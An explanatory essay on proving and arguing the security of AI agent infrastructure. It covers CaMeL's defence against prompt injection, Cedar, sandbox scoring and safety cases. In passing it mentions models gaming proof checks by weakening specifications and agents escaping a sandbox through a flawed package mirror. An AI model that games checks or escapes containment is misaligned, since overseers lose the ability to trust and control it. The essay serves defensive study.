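Language models have become fairly good at writing small programs with proofs. A benchmark for "vericoding", published in September 2025, tested whether models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the language of one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, but on only 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. Today's models probably do better. However, the tasks were mostly short programs, and most of the work on seL4 went into properties that hold across the whole kernel, so we can't infer from these results how much work a proof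 like seL4's would take now.

The seL4 figures suggest that if proofs took no human effort, the total work would fall from over 22 person-years to about two and a half, with about four person-months for the specification and 2.2 person-years for the kernel itself. People would still have to decide what the specification should require and check that the model hadn't weakened it or told the proof assistant to skip a difficult step. Human developers at Cryspen skipped steps this way, and rewarding a model for finished proofs would encourage it to do the same.

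There is less evidence on whether AI systems can find flaws in verified software. They should be able to help with mistakes like the rounding constant, which anyone could have found by comparing a line of the specification with the published standard. An AI system can make that comparison for every line, and a single worked example confirms or refutes each suspected mistake. Omissions from the formal model, such as the moment when a Wi-Fi device installs its key, look much harder to find because there is no faulty line.

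### Guarantee or evidence

Klein and colleagues claim in their 2009 paper on seL4 that complete formal verification is "the only known way to guarantee that a system is free of programming errors". They argue that a proof, unlike testing, covers every case and limits the remaining errors to known places. They expect a cynic to reply that the code now has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They accept this, but point out that seL4's specification is a third as long as the code and much simpler, so people are more likely to notice its mistakes.

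Murray, who worked on the seL4 proofs himself, and van Oorschot think that this way of speaking misleads people. Like Herley and van Oorschot, they argue that mathematics alone cannot show that a real machine is secure. In February 2018 they found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explains why the proofs do not guarantee this.

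Even experts can struggle to work out what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. A proof may also fail to cover a slightly different requirement. seL4's information-flow theorem assumes that the kernel doesn't deliver interrupts from devices, which is a severe restriction for many products. A company that only needs to keep memory separate, and can tolerate leaks through interrupts, might expect a weaker theorem to cover its case, but nobody had proved one.

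They also mention the view that a proof helps mainly because it requires careful thinking. If that is right, a partial proof may be useful, and an easier way of making engineers think carefully might work nearly as well. seL4's 144 defects fit this explanation, since the researchers found them while working on the proof. CompCert's results fit it less well, because competent people had also thought hard about the other compilers.

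The argument about cost is unresolved. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes considerable disagreement over whether verification is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. Jones objected on a mailing list (*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017) that verified systems should be compared with systems that received the same spending on other techniques. Neither Csmith nor HACMS made that comparison. Twenty person-years of testing and review would have found many of seL4's 144 defects, but could not have shown that none remained.

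The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Klein and colleagues write that verification "can never be absolute", and Murray and van Oorschot don't doubt that it improves security. Both sides accept that a proof applies only to the model and only under its assumptions, which someone has to check by other means. Herley and van Oorschot say a formal guarantee concentrates doubt on those assumptions. Both sides also accept that a sound proof removes whole classes of error from the code it covers, so reviewers can focus on the rest.

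A theorem can therefore fairly be called a guarantee about a model, but it gives a customer who runs the software only evidence. That evidence is stronger than a clean test or an auditor's opinion for the errors the theorem covers, but it doesn't apply to anything else. If the company proves its proxy correct, it should send the customer the exact statement of the theorem, a list of everything the proof assumes, and the date on which the proof assistant last checked every step, because the words "formally verified" on a website provide none of this information.

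## What can be proven or argued about an AI agent's infrastructure

A proof needs a specification, and nobody has a useful one for a large language model. Smaller neural networks are sometimes an exception. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could state which advice was right for which values. A coding agent's model accepts any text and may return any text, and a proof assistant can't check a condition like "Fix the bug and do no harm." The same request can also lead to different actions on different runs.

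The software around the model is conventional, and engineers can make precise claims about it, such as "this process cannot write to that folder". Most of what anyone can prove about an AI agent is therefore about its infrastructure.

### Enforcement outside the model

Suppose the program that runs the agent sends every requested action to a separate permission check, which carries out the action only if a written policy permits it. The company can then prove this statement:

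For every possible output of the model, the system carries out an action only if the policy permits it.

The proof is short because it doesn't depend on how the model chose its output. The seL4 proof likewise assumes nothing about what user programs do. The theorem still holds if the company switches to a new model or a prompt injection takes over the current one, whereas testers have to measure the injection rate again for every release.

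The theorem assumes that the check meets the conditions Anderson's panel set for a reference monitor, including that no action can bypass it. These conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and using sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic to limit what it can do. Its engineers have put most of their effort into such limits, and report that many of their most surprising security failures also happened there.

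A permission check is also limited to the information it receives about an action. If the policy lets the agent email customers, a hijacked agent can email a customer the wrong file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible message containing stolen data. A better check would need information about where the data came from.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

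CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps track of this. Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise the newest bug report and email the summary to whoever maintains the faulty module. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the developer's request and writes a short program: fetch the report, summarise it, look up the maintainer's address, send the email. It writes this plan before anyone opens the report.
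2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. To summarise the report, the interpreter calls a "quarantined" model. This model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so all it can do is return a summary.
4. The interpreter attaches a record of origin to every value. The summary's record shows that it came from a bug report, and the address's record shows that it came from the company directory.
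5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the security policy. The policy might require that the recipient's address come from the directory.

If an attacker plants an instruction in the bug report, the quarantined model may follow it and return a misleading summary, but the instruction can't add a step to the plan or replace the recipient. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) compares this with the separation of control flow from data flow in classical software security.

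The guarantee doesn't cover the truth of the summary, so the maintainer may receive false information. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if the report is urgent, also alert the manager", the untrusted text can influence which branch the program takes. The guarantee offers little protection when the user tells the agent to read a file and do whatever it says, because that gives the file's author control of the plan.

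*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following a document's instructions, a case CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack. Three other information-flow defences left much the same cases unsolved. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats this as the limit of what such defences can do. That seems right, because tracking where instructions came from can't separate a harmful one from a harmless one if the user asked the agent to follow both.

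### What CaMeL costs

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the office tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Others who later tested CaMeL agree that it provides strong protection, but they report a larger drop in performance.

*The LLMbda Calculus*, which favours a rival design, reran CaMeL with its policies on and off. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent based on the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed a far smaller share of its tasks. Much of the protection therefore comes from the policies, which someone has to write, and not from the two-model design alone.

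*AutoDojo* (2026) compared defences against attacks that adapt to them. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion the most when there was no attack. The adaptive attacks generally did better against defences that rely on a learned component while the agent runs, such as a model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. This fits the poor results of the model-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight filters.

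CaMeL loses tasks partly because its privileged model has to write its plan before it sees any tool results. An ordinary agent calls a tool, looks at the answer and works out its format. CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance, but AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave it out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports having to add these formats to get reasonable results and describes this as a modest, one-time job. Differences in how carefully testers added the formats may explain part of the gap between the published results.

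*CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for being procedural (written as program code) and "temporally local" (judging each moment by itself). A rule such as "pay each invoice at most once" concerns the whole history of a run. To express such rules, *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about sequences of events, so that a tool can check a plan before the agent starts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the interpreter, which runs a restricted form of Python, because features such as exceptions make programs harder to analyse. It argues for a special-purpose language that builds the labels into its types.

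CaMeL suits office work better than programming. A developer who asks for a summary and an email has specified nearly the whole plan, but a coding agent often can't choose its next step until it has read an error message. Even with CaMeL, the company would still need its sandbox, because the mirror claim assumes that an attacker can run any code inside it. Few companies can buy a CaMeL-style agent yet. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by the security vendor Sophos that was online by May 2026, reported that no mainstream agent product had adopted the design.

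### A policy engine with proven properties

Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, shows what proof can contribute in commercial use. Customers write rules that permit or forbid actions, and an engine applies them to each request. Amazon offers Cedar for ordinary business applications and for checking AI agents' tool calls.

Cedar's developers wrote a mathematical model of the engine and proved, among other things, that it refuses a request unless some rule permits it, and that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. These theorems resemble the ones about the company's proxy. The proofs cover only the model, but customers run a separate, faster program. To check that the two agree, the developers send both of them huge numbers of random requests and compare the answers.

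In 2024 they reported that the proofs found 4 bugs in the part that checks customers' rules for mistakes, and that random testing found 21 more in various parts of the system. Proving the design without running the tests would have missed most of these bugs. Neither proofs nor tests help if the customer writes the wrong rule, such as one that lets the agent read a folder containing access keys.

### The case for verifying AI infrastructure

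In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue for applying formal verification to the systems in which AI developers train and run agents. Their agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. The experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth.

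The argument for proof starts from the weaknesses of supervision. Agents may soon be too numerous and too fast for people to observe more than a small part of what they do. Human approvers grow careless, and reviewing agents may share the blind spots of the agent they review. A proven limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Gekker and colleagues also expect AI models to reduce the work of producing proofs.

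They name three kinds of property worth proving:

- Isolation: a sensitive process stays separate from the others. This would involve verifying the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, and the configuration of the data centre's network.
- Access control: a process can read or write only the resources that the rules grant it. An operator would write "agent A may contact agent B but not agent C", and a proof would show that the actual firewall settings enforce this.
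- Limits on data leaving: a machine or agent can't upload more than a stated amount to outside networks.

A limit on outgoing data is useful when the secret is large. If a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up a terabyte and the network provably lets out at most a gigabyte a day, copying them out would take about 1,000 days. The same limit would not protect the dummy key, which fits into a few dozen bytes. The company with the coding agent needs a limit of zero for every destination except the mirror.

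An AI developer that runs its own agents in its own data centre can inspect all of their traffic. It can therefore use designs that are simpler to verify than those of cloud providers, which must protect their customers' privacy.

The agenda defines formal verification as providing guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended". Such guarantees are out of reach for the model, and for the infrastructure they cover only the properties somebody wrote down. The agenda describes its listed projects more carefully. Several of its contributors would profit from it, as they disclose. Three work for Irregular, which supplied the test environments in Anthropic's incidents, and one co-founded Watertight AI, whose products monitor agents. RAND, the research institute where several others work, had the paper reviewed by people without a financial interest in the outcome.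 The ranking records what experts consider important and is not evidence that verified infrastructure would have prevented particular incidents.

### Scoring a sandbox's boundaries

Few companies will get a verified hypervisor soon, so customers need a way to compare existing sandboxes. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds) describes the March 2026 scoring scheme in more detail. The scheme's seven layers are compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The table applies the scheme's strength scale to the coding agent's network boundary.

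| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | The agent can contact any host |
| 1 | Cooperative: the confined program can ignore the restriction | A setting asks programs to use the proxy |
| 2 | Software-enforced: the program can't get around it, but an operator can change it at any time | All traffic passes through a separate proxy |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced: nobody can relax it during the session | The operating system blocks every address except the mirror's |
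| 4 | Structural: the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can set the control. An on/off switch gets a 1, a list of permitted hosts a 2, and rules that look inside each request a 3.

A product can score high in one layer and low in another. E2B, a cloud sandbox, gets a 4 for compute isolation because each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, but only a 1 for credentials because the agent can read any secrets stored there. Under the scheme's rules, a sandbox addresses data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so E2B alone doesn't address it. georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score in each layer, which is optimistic because two products may leave a gap where they meet. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*,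 a copy of the detailed rules, partly corrects for this with a rule that a layer enforced inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the compute isolation around it.

The strength score describes where enforcement happens, not how much evidence supports it. Under the detailed rules, policy engines such as Cedar get a 2, the same as an engine with no proofs about it. The rules also treat scores based on documentation as preliminary, and users should confirm the high ones with hands-on tests.

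TechRadar points out that the scheme also has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or replacement of stolen credentials, and no measure of how quickly an alert reaches a person. Both mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. TechRadar's columnist, whose company sells infrastructure for coding agents, tried to score OpenAI's sandbox from public statements. He gave the network boundary a 2 and found too little information to score several other layers.

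A higher score might not have protected the company. If the operating system had blocked every address except the mirror's, the network layer would have earned a 3, but the agents could still have reached the flawed mirror. The company can't rely on even a strong network rule without also examining the one service it lets through.

### An assurance case for the package mirror

A customer may now have a proof about the firewall rules, a red team's report, four sandbox tests and a list of scores, but no explanation of how they fit together. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top-level claim to the evidence and assumptions it rests on. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy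 in a given context.

The company's top claim, the checkable version of its mirror claim, is that no process in the sandbox can exchange data with any outside host except the mirror. The company breaks this into sub-claims that together imply it, and assigns evidence to each. The last column shows the company's estimate of the probability that each sub-claim is false. These figures are invented for illustration.

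| Sub-claim | Evidence | Status | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network rules permit only the mirror's address | A machine-checked proof about the rules | Proven | 0.1% |
| All traffic from the sandbox, including name lookups, is subject to these rules | Connection tests, negative tests and a red team's report | Tested | 2% |
| Nothing the agent writes can run outside the sandbox | Attempts to change every hook and start-up file | Tested | 2% |
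| Every laptop has this configuration | A script that checks all laptops each night | Tested | 1% |
| The mirror relays nothing to outside hosts | Requests for unapproved packages; a separate record of the mirror's connections | Partly tested, partly assumed | 10% |
| The operating system and hardware work as documented | Prompt updates and the makers' record | Assumed | 2% |
| There is no other route out | A review by engineers and the red team | Assumed | 3% |

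The probability that at least one sub-claim is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts, here 20.1%, whether or not the doubts are independent. If its estimates are right, the company can therefore be at least 79.9% confident in its top claim, which is much less than the 99.9% it might quote for the proof alone.

More work on the proof would help little, since removing all doubt about it would only reduce the total from 20.1% to 20.0%. Work on the mirror would help more, because the assumption about it is the most likely to fail. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in their mirror. The checkable version of the claim treated the mirror's soundness as a condition, but that doesn't protect customers' data if the condition turns out to be false. The company should make the mirror's soundness a sub-claim and defend it.

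The best defence is probably to remove the need for the assumption. Staff could download and check packages on another machine, then copy them to a mirror that has no outside connection. If this reduced the doubt about the mirror to 2%, the total would fall to 12.1%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar change after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has cut off the whole cluster of machines instead of relying on each sandbox. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape.

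The last row in the table is the easiest to forget because it has no equipment to test. The sub-claims support the top claim only if they cover every route, and the company's first list left out name lookups. The company should also state what the case doesn't cover, such as code that the agent writes and a developer later publishes.

An assurance case should lapse when its conditions change, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit conclusions. A newly reported flaw in the mirror would suspend the top claim until the company repaired and retested the mirror.

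### Safety cases before training runs

AI developers would have to argue for much broader claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the main options. A developer can argue that a system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that effective safeguards are in place, or that the system won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The first argument is hard to make about the hacking abilities of models that have broken into real companies. The second depends largely on infrastructure, so some of its claims can be precise. The third is about the model's behaviour, which has no specification, so it has to rely on tests.

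OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

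The case would cover training, containment and monitoring. In training, people and AI agents would look for tasks that reward a model for cheating. For containment, OpenAI would have recent versions of the model attack the sandboxes and every service the model could reach, and would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. For monitoring, OpenAI would set a deadline for responding to priority alerts and pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledged one in time.

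According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the proposal also requires a dissent report. A member of another team writes it, looking for flaws in the argument and separately assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, OpenAI must start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

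The last rule applies directly to the events of July, when OpenAI closed one route through its mirror and resumed the evaluations two days later. The automatic pause might have made less difference, because a deadline ensures that somebody looks at an alert but doesn't ensure that they understand it. Staff did respond to the alert of 27 June, and advised that there was no need to stop.

The dissent report is a useful idea, although its author has the same employer as the team under review. Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade such a reviewer 1 out of 3 for control, unless the reviewer were more independent than the proposal requires. The people who can veto a run also work for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

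OpenAI said by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases. It has since proposed that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever one of its models is about to pass a defined level of ability. The first such test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce this. The levels would be based partly on how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

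### The Nimrod Review

Other industries have used safety cases for decades, sometimes badly. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to identify such dangers. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated at the government's request and published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

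He concluded that fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot air duct, and that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, so their task became a paperwork exercise to document that assumption. According to the review, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete.

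If Herley is right, thirty years of flying was poor evidence for that assumption. The format of a safety case makes this mistake easier to make. The people writing it start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then collect evidence for it, and their employer usually can't operate the system until they finish. An AI company that has reserved expensive computers for a training run is in much the same position.

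Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but change how people use it. He proposed renaming it the "risk case" to focus attention on what could go wrong. He also wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. The people who operate the equipment would write them rather than leave the work to outside contractors. A seven-row case that the company's own engineers understand would be closer to his idea than a thousand-page case from a consultant.

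OpenAI's dissent report addresses the same problem differently, by making someone responsible for attacking the argument. Its plan to hold the leaders of a training run accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews, could improve safety or harm it. Leaders have a reason to find problems early if they will be blamed for an incident, but they also have a reason to play problems down if their bonuses depend on the case being approved.

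Outsiders could judge whether the process has any effect by asking how many cases the reviewers rejected, what changed after a dissent report, and whether a veto ever stopped a run. The company could also test its reviewers as it tests a scanner, by giving them a case with a deliberate mistake, such as a connection test that still passes when somebody removes the network rule. If they approve it, their approval of the real case is little evidence that the case is sound.
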